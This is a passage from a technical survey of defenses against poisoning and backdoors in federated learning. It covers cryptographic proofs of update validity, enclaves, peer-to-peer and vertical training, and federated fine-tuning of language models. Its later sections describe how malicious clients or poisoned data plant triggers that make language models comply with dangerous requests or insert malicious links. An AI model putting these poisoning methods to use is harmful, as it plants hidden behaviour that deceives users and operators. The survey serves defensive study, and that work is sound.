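These checks add a lot of computation and communication. For 262,000 parameters, a client needed 157 seconds to create its proofs on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a slower one. It sent 75 MB, 72 times as much as without encryption. With 48 clients and a CIFAR-10 model of 273,000 parameters, a round took 21 seconds with ordinary secure aggregation and an estimated 2,250 seconds with the length check.

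Lycklama and colleagues offer two shortcuts. The first compresses the update to 40,000 numbers, which cut the round to 208 seconds but lowered accuracy from 85% to 82%. The second limits the size of each change instead of the update's total length, and checks only a random sample that the server picks after the clients have committed to their updates. Sampling cut the round to 131 seconds. If 0.5% of the changes are too large, about 3,700 checks will miss them all less than once in 100 million attempts.

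The second shortcut gives weaker protection. With 3,700 checks on 262,000 parameters, a single oversized change would go undetected almost 99% of the time. Limiting each change also limits the update's total length only loosely. If all 273,000 changes are at the limit, the update is 522 times as long as that limit. The evidence that clipping stops some backdoors comes mostly from limits on total length, so it may not apply to limits on each change.

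### Removing an update that fails

Lycklama and colleagues write that the server in RoFL discards an update whose proof fails. But *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2022) argues that RoFL can only abort the round, because recovering the sum involves every client's mask. If so, an attacker could stall training by sending invalid proofs, at least until the server had excluded all of the attacker's clients.

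EIFFeL can drop a bad update and keep the rest. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update is valid, into shares, one for every other client, and the clients check one another. Because a client knows its own update, it can run the whole validity check itself and record the result of every multiplication. It encodes the inputs of these multiplications in two polynomials, f and g, and the results in a third, h. If the calculation is correct, f × g = h everywhere, but if it contains an error, they are equal at only a few points, so one test at a random point almost certainly exposes it. In the paper's tests, the chance of missing an error was about one in a trillion.

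An error-correcting code lets the server correctly decide whether to reject an update, as long as fewer than a third of the clients lie. If the server rejects the update, the clients leave its shares out of the sum.

EIFFeL supports any check that depends on a single update and public settings. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tried a length bound, the distance from an update that the server had trained on public data, and two comparisons of direction. An attacker who knows the public settings can train an update to pass, which limits how much this flexibility helps against backdoors.

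### Making the proofs cheaper

*ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) uses a more compact proof. It relies on the fact that an integer is the sum of four squares if and only if it is not negative. Suppose the update is (3, 5) and the bound on its length is 7. The squared length is 34, and 49 − 34 = 15 = 3² + 2² + 1² + 1². The client commits to 3, 2, 1 and 1 and proves that the equation holds. For an update of (6, 5), the difference would be −12, and no four squares add up to that.

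One version of ACORN aborts when it detects a bad update. Another finds and removes the clients responsible, but needs about 9 to 13 rounds of messages to compute a single sum. That many rounds is a problem with phones, which can drop out partway through. If 1% drop out in each round, 13 rounds lose about 12% of the phones, compared with 3% for three rounds.

RiseFL, by Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, checks the length only approximately. After the clients have committed to their updates, everyone generates the same k random vectors a₁ to aₖ. Each client proves that its update u satisfies

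Σₜ ⟨aₜ, u⟩² ≤ γB²

where B is the length bound and ⟨aₜ, u⟩ is the inner product. Each squared inner product equals the squared length on average, so the sum is about k times the squared length. The server sets γ somewhat above k so that honest updates practically never fail.

With 1,000 vectors, the client proves limits on 1,000 numbers instead of on every parameter. An update 1.2 times as long as the bound will very likely pass, but one 1.4 times as long will almost certainly fail. The client must commit to its update before learning the vectors. Otherwise, an attacker could send an enormous update at right angles to all of them, and the sum would be zero.

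*Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) reduces the number of message rounds to three while still removing bad updates. Each client encrypts its update with a short key and gives shares of the key to a committee of, for example, 512 clients. The committee helps the server recover the sum of the keys, which decrypts only the sum of the updates. A committee member that receives a false share can prove this to the server, so a malicious member can't get an honest client removed with a false complaint.

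For about 16,000 parameters, a client took about 15 seconds to create the proofs and sent 660 KB. The tests assumed that at most 5% of clients were malicious, and every change had to be a whole number from −6 to 6. Ma and colleagues designed the system for small models and consider large language models out of scope.

| System | Server, for privacy | Permitted checks | After a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
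| RoFL | May break the protocol (claimed) | Length or largest change | Round aborts |
| EIFFeL | May break the protocol | Any check of one update with public settings | Client removed |
| ACORN, removal version | Must follow the protocol | Length or largest change | Client removed |
| RiseFL | May break the protocol | Approximate length, or comparison with a public vector | Client removed |
| Armadillo | Must follow the protocol | Length and largest change | Client removed |

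The entry for RoFL is marked "claimed" because, as Ma and colleagues point out, nobody has published a formal proof that the privacy guarantee holds when the checks are included.

Zhu and colleagues timed four of the systems on one machine with 100 clients:

| System | Client time, 10,000 parameters | Client time, 100,000 parameters | Server time, 100,000 parameters | Data per client, 100,000 parameters |
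|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | 161 s | 1,536 s | 19 s | 12,500 MB |
| RoFL | 46.9 s | 502 s | 8,563 s | 36.6 MB |
| ACORN | 25.3 s | 261 s | 5,091 s | 0.3 MB |
| RiseFL | 2.3 s | 9.3 s | 219 s | 3.5 MB |

With a million parameters, the first three ran out of memory, while RiseFL took 79 seconds per client and 22 minutes on the server. ResNet-18 has 11 times as many parameters.

These figures probably exaggerate RiseFL's lead. Zhu and colleagues had to write their own version of EIFFeL, which took 161 seconds for a task that Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had timed at about 11 seconds, though on a faster machine and with lighter cryptographic settings. For ACORN, Bell and colleagues report less than 80 seconds per client for updates of 250,000 numbers. If the time scales in proportion to update size, ACORN would take about 32 seconds for 100,000 numbers, which would make RiseFL about three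 times as fast instead of 28 times.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of an update's length doesn't verify the data behind it. An attacker who clips its own update can produce a valid proof, and RoFL's tests showed that a patient attacker can still plant a backdoor on rare inputs this way. EIFFeL's two direction checks have a similar gap, because an update can point mostly in the right direction and still contain a small malicious part.

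Even a proof that the client ran the training software correctly would not rule out a backdoor, because correct training on photographs of Southwest planes labeled "truck" also produces one. The client would also have to prove that its labels were right, and no calculation on the update can establish that.

What the proofs do achieve is to restore clipping, which secure aggregation had taken away. That helps phones much more than hospitals.

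### Splitting updates between servers

The cost falls sharply if clients can rely on two servers not to collude. Each client splits its update into two random-looking shares and sends one to each server. Here are the same three updates, again with numbers that wrap around at 1,000:

| Client | Update | First server receives | Second server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 437 | 573 |
| B | −10 | 812 | 178 |
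| C | 5 | 256 | 749 |
| Total | 5 | 505 | 500 |

Neither server can learn anything from its own column. The two totals add up to 1,005, which wraps around to 5. To remove a client, both servers just leave out its shares.

Prio, a system for collecting private statistics, introduced the kind of proof that EIFFeL later adapted. Prio's servers check the proof together and learn only whether the submission is valid. One honest server is enough to protect privacy, but the verdict is reliable only if all the servers are honest. ELSA, a protocol by Rathee (2023), brings this approach to federated learning with two servers. Rathee also states that no defense can stop all poisoning.

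The difficulty is finding someone to run the second server. Companies told Lycklama and colleagues that organizations had struggled to set up such an arrangement, even with an outside nonprofit. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, who all worked or interned at Meta, call it unrealistic for a company training on its own users' data, since an independent party would have to do an equal share of the computing for a model it doesn't need. This objection is weaker for a group of hospitals, because two members, or a member and a regulator, could run the servers, and both would have a reason to want the model.

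### Why distances cost more than sums

Servers can add shares without talking to each other, but to multiply two hidden numbers they generally have to exchange messages. A sum needs no multiplications. A length check needs one per parameter, and the client can do these itself and prove the results. The squared distance between two clients' updates,

‖u − v‖² = Σⱼ (uⱼ − vⱼ)²

also needs one per parameter, but neither client knows both updates, so neither can do the work in advance.

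The number of pairs adds to the computation. With 1,000 clients and a million parameters, checking the length of every update takes a billion multiplications, while comparing every pair of updates takes about 500 billion. Clustering then has to compare these distances with one another. Because each step depends on earlier results that the servers aren't allowed to see, they have to run every possible branch and keep the correct result hidden among the others.

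FLAME has a private version, first published as FLGuard, in which two servers calculate the distances, cluster the clients and clip the updates using secret shares. It uses a simpler clustering algorithm than ordinary FLAME to save work. Both servers have to follow the protocol. Encryption doesn't fix FLAME's weaknesses, so a lone attacker near the center of the group would still pass.

BREA, an earlier system, runs Multi-Krum with a single server by having the clients help calculate the distances between their updates. To save computation, it reveals every distance to the server, which can then tell which clients have similar data. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues found that EIFFeL was 2.5 times as fast as BREA with 50 clients and 18.5 times as fast with 250.

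In ByzSFL, each client calculates the weight that its own update should get in the average and proves that it did so correctly. This avoids most of the calculation on encrypted data. But the proof shows only that the client applied the weighting rule correctly, so it will still be valid if the rule gives a high weight to a carefully shaped malicious update.

For a small group, the extra computation needed to measure distances between updates may be acceptable. With ten hospitals, comparing every pair of updates takes only 4.5 times as many multiplications as checking each update's length. Private clustering is therefore most practical when there are few clients, which is also when summing the updates gives each client the least privacy.

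### Trusted hardware

The server can avoid most of this overhead by using a secure enclave, which CrowdGuard uses on clients' devices. The server decrypts the updates only inside the enclave, where the operator can't read them. Before a client sends anything, the processor signs a statement identifying the program the enclave is running, which the client can check against published code.

Inside the enclave, the server could run FLAME, Krum or any other defense on unencrypted updates. CrowdGuard's timings suggest that the slowdown is modest compared with that of proofs. But clients have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and their updates would be exposed if someone found a way to read the enclave from outside.

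Google uses this approach in its "confidential federated computations". Phones encrypt their contributions so that only approved code in an enclave can open them, and the enclave releases the results with differential privacy. This shows outsiders how the server treats the phones' data, but not whether the contributions are malicious. There appears to be no public documentation of a deployed system that runs a backdoor detector on individual updates inside an enclave, although the hardware would allow it.

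In 2026, Google combined enclaves with a form of secure aggregation in which each client sends a single message. The secure aggregation protects the updates even if someone breaks into the enclave. However, running a detector inside the enclave would offer no advantage if the detector received only the sum.

### Testing the sums of small groups

The server can also divide the clients into random groups, run secure aggregation within each group, and test the group sums. This needs no proofs or special hardware, and the server can apply any defense that works on ordinary updates to the sums. But a group of ten hides each client among only nine others, however many clients take part in the round.

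Averaging also makes a subtle attack harder to find. In a group of ten clients with one attacker, the malicious part of the average shrinks to a tenth of its original size, while the random differences between honest groups are still about a third as large as those between individual honest clients. The attacker therefore stands out about a third as much as it would alone, though an update scaled up by a large factor would still be obvious.

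Suppose 1,000 clients are split into 100 groups of ten. If 1% of the clients are malicious, about ten groups will contain an attacker, and dropping those groups also discards about 90 honest clients. If 10% are malicious, about 65 groups will contain an attacker, and a defense that relies on most groups being honest will fail. SAFELearning assigns clients to groups at random without telling them who else is in their group, so attackers can't gather in one group. It also reveals only some of each group's parameters to the server.

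Changing the groups every round protects against attackers but can expose honest clients who return with similar updates. Suppose A, B and C keep sending 10, −10 and 5, and the server sees the sums of different pairs in different rounds. A and B add up to 0, A and C to 15, and B and C to −5, so the server can calculate A's update as (0 + 15 + 5) / 2 = 10. This problem affects ten hospitals that train together in every round, but not phones that take part only once. If the hospitals work in pairs, each can also find its partner's update by subtracting its own from the pair's sum.

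## Training without a central server or with features split between parties

Hospitals that cannot agree on who should run a server can train without one. In decentralized (or peer-to-peer) learning, each participant, called a node, keeps its own model and exchanges it only with its neighbors in a network. In every round, node i trains on its own data, sends the result to its neighbors and averages the models it receives with its own:

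wᵢ ← Σⱼ aᵢⱼ wⱼ

Here aᵢⱼ is the weight that node i gives to node j's model. The weights add up to one and are zero for nodes that are not neighbors. Each node keeps its own local model, and these models gradually become similar, but there is no global model. No node sees all the updates, so each has to defend itself using the few models it receives.

### Why the attacker's position matters

Suppose ten hospitals are connected in a line, and each gives equal weight to its own model and its neighbors' models. Hospital 2 is malicious. It makes up 10% of the network, but it is hospital 1's only neighbor. One parameter starts at 0 in every model. Honest training doesn't change it, but hospital 2 always sends a value of 1.

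| Hospital | Share of received models that are malicious | Parameter after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.88 |
| 3 | 50% | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.04 |
| 6 to 10 | 0% | 0 |

If a server averaged all ten models, the parameter would be 0.27 for everyone. Without a server, the attacker does more damage to nearby participants and less to distant ones. Replacing the average with the median or Krum doesn't help hospital 1, which has only its own model and the attacker's to choose from.

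Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, measure how exposed a network is to a given set of malicious nodes:

exposure = (1/h) Σᵢ Σₖ Σₜ (Aᵗ)ᵢₖ

where i runs over the h honest nodes, k over the malicious ones and t over the training rounds. A is the table of weights aᵢⱼ, and the entry (Aᵗ)ᵢₖ is the share of node k's influence that reaches node i after t steps. An attacker who knows the network can calculate this before training and choose which nodes to compromise. The formula assumes plain averaging, but the positions it picked also worked well against robust rules. Most of the earlier papers that Gabrielli and Tolomei reviewed placed attackers at random or ad hoc, so some defenses may have looked good only because the attackers were badly placed.

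In other networks, the attackers' position mainly affects how quickly the attack works. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023) simulated 60 nodes, three of them malicious, learning to recognize digits in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*. When the models had reached 90% to 93% accuracy, attackers at well-connected nodes were about twice as successful as attackers at random ones. Once accuracy reached 97%, the backdoor worked well wherever the attackers were. No two nodes were more than three steps apart, so the backdoor had less distance to cover than in a long line. Networks with a few highly connected hubs were the most vulnerable.

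### Trusting neighbors less

An honest node can clip its neighbors' updates more tightly than its own, because only the neighbors' updates might be malicious. In tests by Syros and colleagues, a single clipping bound of 0.25 for all updates reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 40% but greatly lowered accuracy. A bound of 0.1 for neighbors and 1 for the node itself reduced ASR to 0% with 96% accuracy, even with 10% malicious nodes.

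On CIFAR-10, nodes had to train without clipping for about the first 50 rounds, until their models were similar enough to learn from one another. Attackers face no limit during those rounds. Syros and colleagues left the study of attackers who know about the defense to future work.

### Asking the sender's other neighbors

*Your Neighbors Know* presents Argus, a defense that lets nodes combine what they find. Biswas and colleagues first showed how far a backdoor can spread. With one attacker among 16 nodes, the average attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR-10 reached about 60%, and it still reached 34% when honest nodes rejected 75% of the attacker's updates.

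In Argus, each node examines every model it receives. For each class, it searches for a small pattern that makes the model assign the node's own images to that class. The search needs at most one image per class. If a pattern works more than half the time, the node treats the model as suspicious.

This search alone raises too many false alarms, because an honest model trained mostly on cats also tends to classify other images as cats. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.25, nodes that used only this search rejected 82% of all updates. The node therefore requests results from the sender's other neighbors, which have searched the same model using different images. They should find similar patterns in the same place if the backdoor is real, whereas patterns from false alarms depend on each node's data and look unrelated.

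To compare two patterns, the node keeps the strongest 5% of pixels in each and calculates a standard image-similarity score. The threshold for CIFAR-10 is 0.42, which only 1% of randomly generated pairs exceed. If enough neighbors have a matching pattern, the node rejects the update. After two rejections in a row, it stops using the sender's models, and if it rejects another update within three rounds, it excludes the sender permanently.

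This defense requires an honest witness rather than an honest majority. Hospital 1 could use it even though its only neighbor is malicious, because it could ask hospital 3.

The main tests used 16 nodes with three neighbors each. Two were malicious and gave false answers when other nodes queried them about a model. The table gives ASR, then main-task accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results use a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. TinyImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

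| Defense | CIFAR-10 | FEMNIST | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% / 43.2% | 99.8% / 69.4% | 46.9% / 28.3% |
| Two clipping bounds | 24.9% / 38.4% | 57.7% / 68.0% | 9.4% / 20.0% |
| Multi-Krum among neighbors | 15.1% / 47.4% | 0.0% / 73.2% | 0.0% / 37.3% |
| Argus | 1.7% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 72.8% | 0.0% / 43.3% |
| All attackers known | 0.1% / 54.7% | 0.0% / 73.5% | 0.0% / 48.2% |

The two clipping bounds did much worse here than in the tests by Syros and colleagues. Multi-Krum did well partly because the attackers ignored their neighbors' models to preserve the backdoor, so their models drifted from the others. Attackers who kept averaging their models with their neighbors' would be harder to detect by distance.

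Argus is weakest when too few honest nodes can confirm that an update is malicious. On a ring of 16 nodes with two adjacent attackers, the honest node next to each attacker had no honest node to ask. ASR was 48.5% at those two nodes and averaged 5.7% at the other honest nodes. When four of eight fully connected nodes were malicious, a node needed three confirmations to protect honest senders from false accusations. With that requirement, Argus caught only 16% of malicious updates, and ASR was 26%.

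The defense also searches only for small patches. It isn't designed for semantic backdoors, and Biswas and colleagues didn't test it against optimized triggers such as IBA's. Each node runs a separate search for every class, so a round took 3.7 times as long on FEMNIST and nine times as long on TinyImageNet. The search would be impractical for word prediction.

### Stronger attacks on peer-to-peer training

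Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026), in *BackDFL*, tested 13 defenses against optimized triggers in a network of 20 nodes, each with ten neighbors, where 15% of nodes were malicious. They report ASR for the worst-affected honest node. On CIFAR-10, IBA's ASR was at least 68% against every defense, though some of this may come from triggers that fool even a clean model. On traffic signs, six defenses kept IBA's ASR at 10% or below when the nodes had similar data, but only three kept it below 50% when the data differed more (Dirichlet parameter 0.5).

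Bouchiha and colleagues give two reasons why defenses designed for a central server work less well when nodes exchange models with their neighbors. Each node receives too few models to establish what is normal. It also compares those models with its own, which gradually absorbs the backdoor, so malicious models start to look normal.

The shape of the network changed the results too. Without a defense, peak ASR for Neurotoxin on phone-sensor data was 65% in a network of 50 nodes with ten neighbors each, and 98% on a ring. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that a backdoor fades with distance on a ring. The two findings are compatible if the 98% comes from a node next to an attacker. A hospital in that position needs to know the worst case, which an average over all nodes would hide.

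### When parties hold different features

So far, all participants have had the same kind of data about different people. In vertical federated learning, they have different data about the same people. For example, an insurer might want to predict an applicant's risk from a clinic's records and a wearable-device maker's readings. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, describe how this works with neural networks:

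1. The parties use a private matching protocol to find the people they have in common.
2. The clinic and the device maker each run their own network on a person's data and send the insurer its output, a list of numbers called an embedding.
3. The insurer joins the embeddings and feeds them into a "top model", which makes the prediction.
4. The insurer compares the prediction with the correct label and sends each supplier the gradient for its embedding. The supplier uses this to improve its network.

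In symbols, the prediction is

ŷ = F(f₁(x₁), …, f_N(x_N))

where xᵢ is supplier i's data about the person, fᵢ is its network and F is the top model.

The suppliers are also needed for every prediction after training, which gives an attacker an unusual advantage. During training, a malicious device maker can add a pattern to certain embeddings so that the top model associates the pattern with "low risk". The device maker can later add the same pattern to the embedding of an applicant it wants approved, without changing anything about the applicant.

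Krum, FLAME and similar defenses can't be used here because suppliers don't send model updates. Comparing the parameters of their networks would be meaningless, since the networks process different features and may have different designs. If only one company has the heart-rate data, the insurer also has no majority to compare it with. To exclude a suspected supplier, the insurer would usually have to rebuild the system, because the top model needs that supplier's embedding.

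Defenses instead act on what the insurer can see and change. The insurer can normalize embeddings or drop parts of them, and it can add noise to the gradients it returns or remove some of their values. It can also check whether one supplier's embedding fits with the others and try to repair it if it doesn't.

### What BVBench found

Zhao and colleagues built BVBench, a benchmark with nine attacks and eight defenses. They argue that a realistic attacker knows nothing about the task, including the number of classes, what they mean and which examples belong to each. None of the nine attacks is feasible under these conditions, because each needs some of this knowledge. The defenses designed for vertical learning have a similar problem, since they all rely on embeddings known to be clean.

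This threat model may be too strict. A device maker that supplies data to an insurer can guess a lot about the task, and an employee who is also a customer may know one label. Two of the attacks need only one labeled example from the target class.

BVBench therefore also tests the attacks with the knowledge they require. These are the attack success rates for four of them, averaged over all target classes:

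| Dataset | Classes | No backdoor | BackSplitVFL | LMP | LFBA | VILLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10.0% | 88.0% | 92.0% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| Satellite | 4 | 25.0% | 100% | 69.4% | 21.1% | 15.1% |
| KUHAR | 18 | 5.6% | 72.1% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| PTB-XL | 5 | 20.0% | 98.8% | 58.3% | 78.4% | 26.3% |
| Vehicle | 3 | 33.3% | 87.6% | 96.2% | 95.1% | 40.9% |
| NUS-WIDE | 2 | 50.0% | 82.0% | 100% | 98.4% | 55.3% |

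Each value in the "no backdoor" column is one divided by the number of classes, because Zhao and colleagues count test examples that already belong to the target class. VILLAIN's 55.3% on NUS-WIDE is therefore hardly better than no attack. But BackSplitVFL works on every dataset, which is hard to reconcile with Zhao and colleagues' conclusion that no attack is consistently strong.

Earlier papers mostly used CIFAR-10, artificially dividing each image's features between parties, and often reported success rates above 80%. The other five datasets, by contrast, have natural divisions. Zhao and colleagues also gave all attacks the same training setup. But they reused settings from CIFAR-10 on the other datasets, so an attacker who tuned the attack to the task might do better.

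An attack's measured success can depend heavily on the target class and on when in training it is measured. On the Vehicle data, one attack's success rate fell from 100% to 0% between consecutive passes over the training data and was back at 100% two passes later. On Satellite, almost all attacks did best when the target was the most common class. Results for a single target class at the end of a single training run could therefore be misleading.

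The defenses were just as inconsistent. On NUS-WIDE, adding noise to the gradients reduced the average ASR from 82.8% to 54.4%, close to the 50% expected without a backdoor, and accuracy fell by only about two points. On PTB-XL, the same defense cut accuracy from 41.9% to 14.2%. A defense can also block the attacker's chosen answer without restoring the correct one. On Vehicle, the VFLMonitor defense reduced ASR from 73.7% to 29.0%, but accuracy on inputs with the trigger was only 31.8%.

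Detection looks more promising. When an attack worked well, Zhao and colleagues could separate malicious embeddings from honest ones almost perfectly by looking at the largest value in each. An insurer could send flagged applications to a human underwriter instead of repairing the prediction. Two of the attacks, BackSplitVFL and VILLAIN, limit the values in their embeddings to make them less conspicuous. BackSplitVFL allows values as large as the largest found in honest embeddings, but these are rare enough to stand out. An attacker could set a tighter limit, although in these tests the attacks that were harder to detect were often ineffective.

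## Language models trained or fine-tuned by many parties

In federated instruction tuning, clients fine-tune an existing language model together, each on its own examples of requests and good answers. The clients are usually companies or institutions, because a phone cannot fine-tune a model with billions of parameters.

### Adapters and free text

Sending billions of parameters in every round would be slow, so clients usually share only small adapter matrices, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). The original weights W stay fixed. Training changes two thin matrices, A and B, and the model adds their product to W:

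W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 4, B has 4,096 rows and four columns, and A has four rows and 4,096 columns. Together, A and B hold 32,768 numbers, 0.2% as many as W.

The server normally averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately. In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out that if the server also checks them separately, it never examines their product, although only the product changes the model. Suppose the matrices are single numbers, and honest clients send either 1 and 2 or 2 and 1, so the product is always 2. An attacker who sends 2 and 2 gets a product of 4, though neither number is unusual.

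Text also gives the attacker a wider choice of triggers and outputs. The trigger can be a rare string, an ordinary word such as "Firstly", a topic such as OpenAI, or the style of the Bible. The output can be a fixed sentence, a refusal, a hostile tone or compliance with dangerous requests. Researchers also have to test the model without the trigger, because an attack can change how it responds in general. In one experiment in *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), malicious clients trained a LLaMA 2 model to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger appeared. The model complied with 48% of these requests with the trigger and 44% without it, so the attack had mostly made the model more compliant in general instead of planting a backdoor.

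### Older defenses on adapter updates

Chen and colleagues tested defenses with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. All ten took part in every round. When the backdoor made the LLaMA model respond negatively, the average attack success rate over five attacks was 68% without a defense, 74% with FLAME and 72% with FreqFed. FLAME caught only 16% of the malicious updates and rejected half of the honest ones.

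The likely reason is that the four malicious clients sent very similar updates while the honest ones were scattered. FLAME keeps a group of at least six of the ten clients, which could easily be all four attackers and two honest clients. Two other defenses did no better overall. RFA, the geometric median, left ASR between 47% and 91%. Differential privacy at ε = 3 reduced ASR to zero, but the model then produced gibberish.

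Chen and colleagues' defense, FedGraph, detects this excessive similarity. It links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8, then describes each client by its position in the network, such as its number of links. If the four attackers are all linked to one another, each has three links, while six scattered honest clients have none. The honest clients now look alike in this description, so clustering can find them. FedGraph caught 95.5% of malicious updates on average, wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones and reduced ASR for negative responses to 0% on the LLaMA model.

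FedGraph probably shares FoolsGold's weaknesses, since a lone attacker would have no links either and several attackers could add different noise to their updates. The results also warrant caution. Chen and colleagues report a perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, of about 256,000 with plain averaging and 353 with FedGraph. Guessing at random from the model's whole vocabulary would give a perplexity below 256,000, so either the undefended model had broken down or the measurement was faulty.

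Other tests of adapters used malicious clients who train on harmful answers without any trigger. In *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), three of the ten clients were malicious in this way. In one test with Llama 3.1 8B, the share of dangerous requests that the model handled safely fell from 76% to 15%. Seven older defenses, including Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLAME, left it between 11% and 21%. The setup was hard on them because the server sampled only three clients per round. Attackers would be the majority in about 18% of rounds, and no rule that trusts the majority can work in those rounds.

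Before federated training began, Tao and colleagues instead trained a simple classifier to tell harmful adapter updates from honest ones. The best version restored the safe share to 77%. The classifier needs examples of the attack, which here came from the same collections of harmful text that the attackers used. It also needs every client to start from the same random adapter values, and each base model may need its own classifier. It is unclear whether the classifier would recognize a backdoor with an unfamiliar trigger.

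In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation for such failures. Honest clients train the model to answer ordinary requests directly and in detail, and malicious clients train it to answer dangerous requests the same way, so the two groups' updates look alike. Six older defenses improved safety by at most four percentage points, while fine-tuning the averaged model on safe answers written by a language model improved it by up to 69 points. This repair works because the defender knows which behavior to correct, which is usually not the case with a backdoor.

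### When honest clients hold the poison

All of these defenses assume that the poison comes from malicious clients. But companies often fine-tune models on user conversations, crowdsourced answers or public datasets, and an outsider can add poisoned examples to any of these. Honest clients then unknowingly train on those examples.

Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, spread poisoned examples across the data of ten honest clients fine-tuning seven-billion-parameter models. The examples trained the models to add a malicious link to their answers. The attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 70% when 2% of every client's data was poisoned, and was around 95% at 6% and above.

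Averaging helps this attack because the many other differences between clients' updates partly cancel, while the backdoor pushes every affected update in the same direction. Krum and FreqFed kept the attack success rate close to zero while fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, but failed once a majority did. The backdoor's share of the updates also peaks early and shrinks once the model has learned the backdoor, so a detector has little to find in later rounds.

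Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, therefore have the clients search for individual poisoned examples before training starts. The method relies on a difference in what the model has to learn. Ordinary examples pair different questions with different answers, whereas a backdoor pairs many different questions with one answer. Models learn that simpler pattern faster, and it should show up in the low frequencies of an example's gradient. ProtegoFed works as follows:

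1. Each client computes the gradient g of every example for one B matrix in the model's last layer. It converts g to frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, ĝ = C₁ g C₂ᵀ, where C₁ and C₂ are fixed tables of waves.
2. The client compresses the results to two dimensions and clusters them. If the clusters are poorly separated, it treats all its examples as clean for now. It sends the server the center of its largest cluster, calculated from the uncompressed frequencies.
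3. The server clusters the centers it receives, averages those in the largest group and sends this global center back.
4. Each client adds the global center to its own examples and clusters them again. It keeps the examples that land in the same cluster as the global center and deletes the rest.

Suppose three clients have 100 examples each, of which 10, 10 and 70 are poisoned. The third client's largest cluster is the poisoned one, so working alone it would keep the wrong examples. The server receives two clean centers and one poisoned center, and bases the global center on the two clean ones. The third client then uses the global center to delete its 70 poisoned examples and keep the other 30.

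The main tests used 25 clients with similar data, 10% of it poisoned, and four question-answering datasets. The triggers were rare strings, a sentence about a 3D movie, a combination of words, and biblical style. ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples, with a perfect score in 14 of the 16 tests, and ASR was zero in all of them. These are the attack success rates for the sentence trigger:

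| Defense | WebQA | FreebaseQA | CoQA | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4% | 94.3% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Krum | 97.8% | 92.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.5% | 94.3% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| FreqFed | 98.9% | 96.8% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| GraCeFul, run by each client alone | 31.9% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| ProtegoFed | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GraCeFul also clusters examples by frequency, but it was designed for centralized training and works poorly when each client has few examples. Sharing the cluster centers largely solves that problem.

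ProtegoFed also reduced ASR to zero on FreebaseQA with nine models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Judging by the published scores, it also removed about 3% of the clean examples in the test where it found 92% of the poison, and about 9% with the smallest model. When no data was poisoned, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The filtering took about 13 seconds, or roughly 1% of the training time.

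ProtegoFed's global center has to come from clean data. In one test, 60% of the clients had mostly poisoned data, but they were split evenly between two backdoors, so the clean clients were still the largest group. ProtegoFed found 98.8% of the poisoned examples, compared with 11.1% without the global center. If all the poisoned clients had shared one backdoor, the server would probably have chosen the poisoned center, and clients would have deleted their clean data.

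A bigger uncertainty is how the method handles open-ended outputs. All the main tests used the same fixed sentence with a link as the attacker's output, which is the many-to-one pattern ProtegoFed is designed to detect. When Zhao and colleagues paired one trigger with four different outputs, ProtegoFed found only 62% of the poisoned examples. That attack barely worked even without a defense (ASR below 1%), and they argue that an attacker can't vary the outputs and still plant a strong backdoor. One experiment with four fixed outputs is weak evidence for that claim. A better test would be a backdoor that makes a model disparage a company in different words each time.

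Malicious clients can also skip the filter. When 40% of clients did so and sent false centers, honest clients still found 99.5% of their poisoned examples, but the final model had an ASR of 40%. Adding FreqFed on the server reduced the ASR to zero. FreqFed failed against the same share of attackers in Chen and colleagues' tests, where honest clients' data varied more. It therefore seems to work for adapters only when honest clients have fairly similar data.

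The filter doesn't require the server to see individual updates, so it could run alongside secure aggregation. However, the centers are less private than they look, because inverting the cosine transform turns each one into roughly an average gradient over part of a client's data. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) describes how a malicious server could use text recovered from gradients to plant its own backdoor.

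### Pretraining with strangers

Some projects go further and pretrain a language model from scratch over the internet, on many contributors' computers. The main purpose is to pool computing power, so the training text can be public. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of the runs below and compares it with two earlier ones that admitted only approved participants. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) presents the first run that anyone could join without approval. *Agora* (2026) presents Pluralis-8B, a model trained for 40 days on 330 contributor nodes, most of which used consumer graphics cards.

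| Run | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants |
| First Gauntlet run | 1.2 billion | Not given | Anyone |
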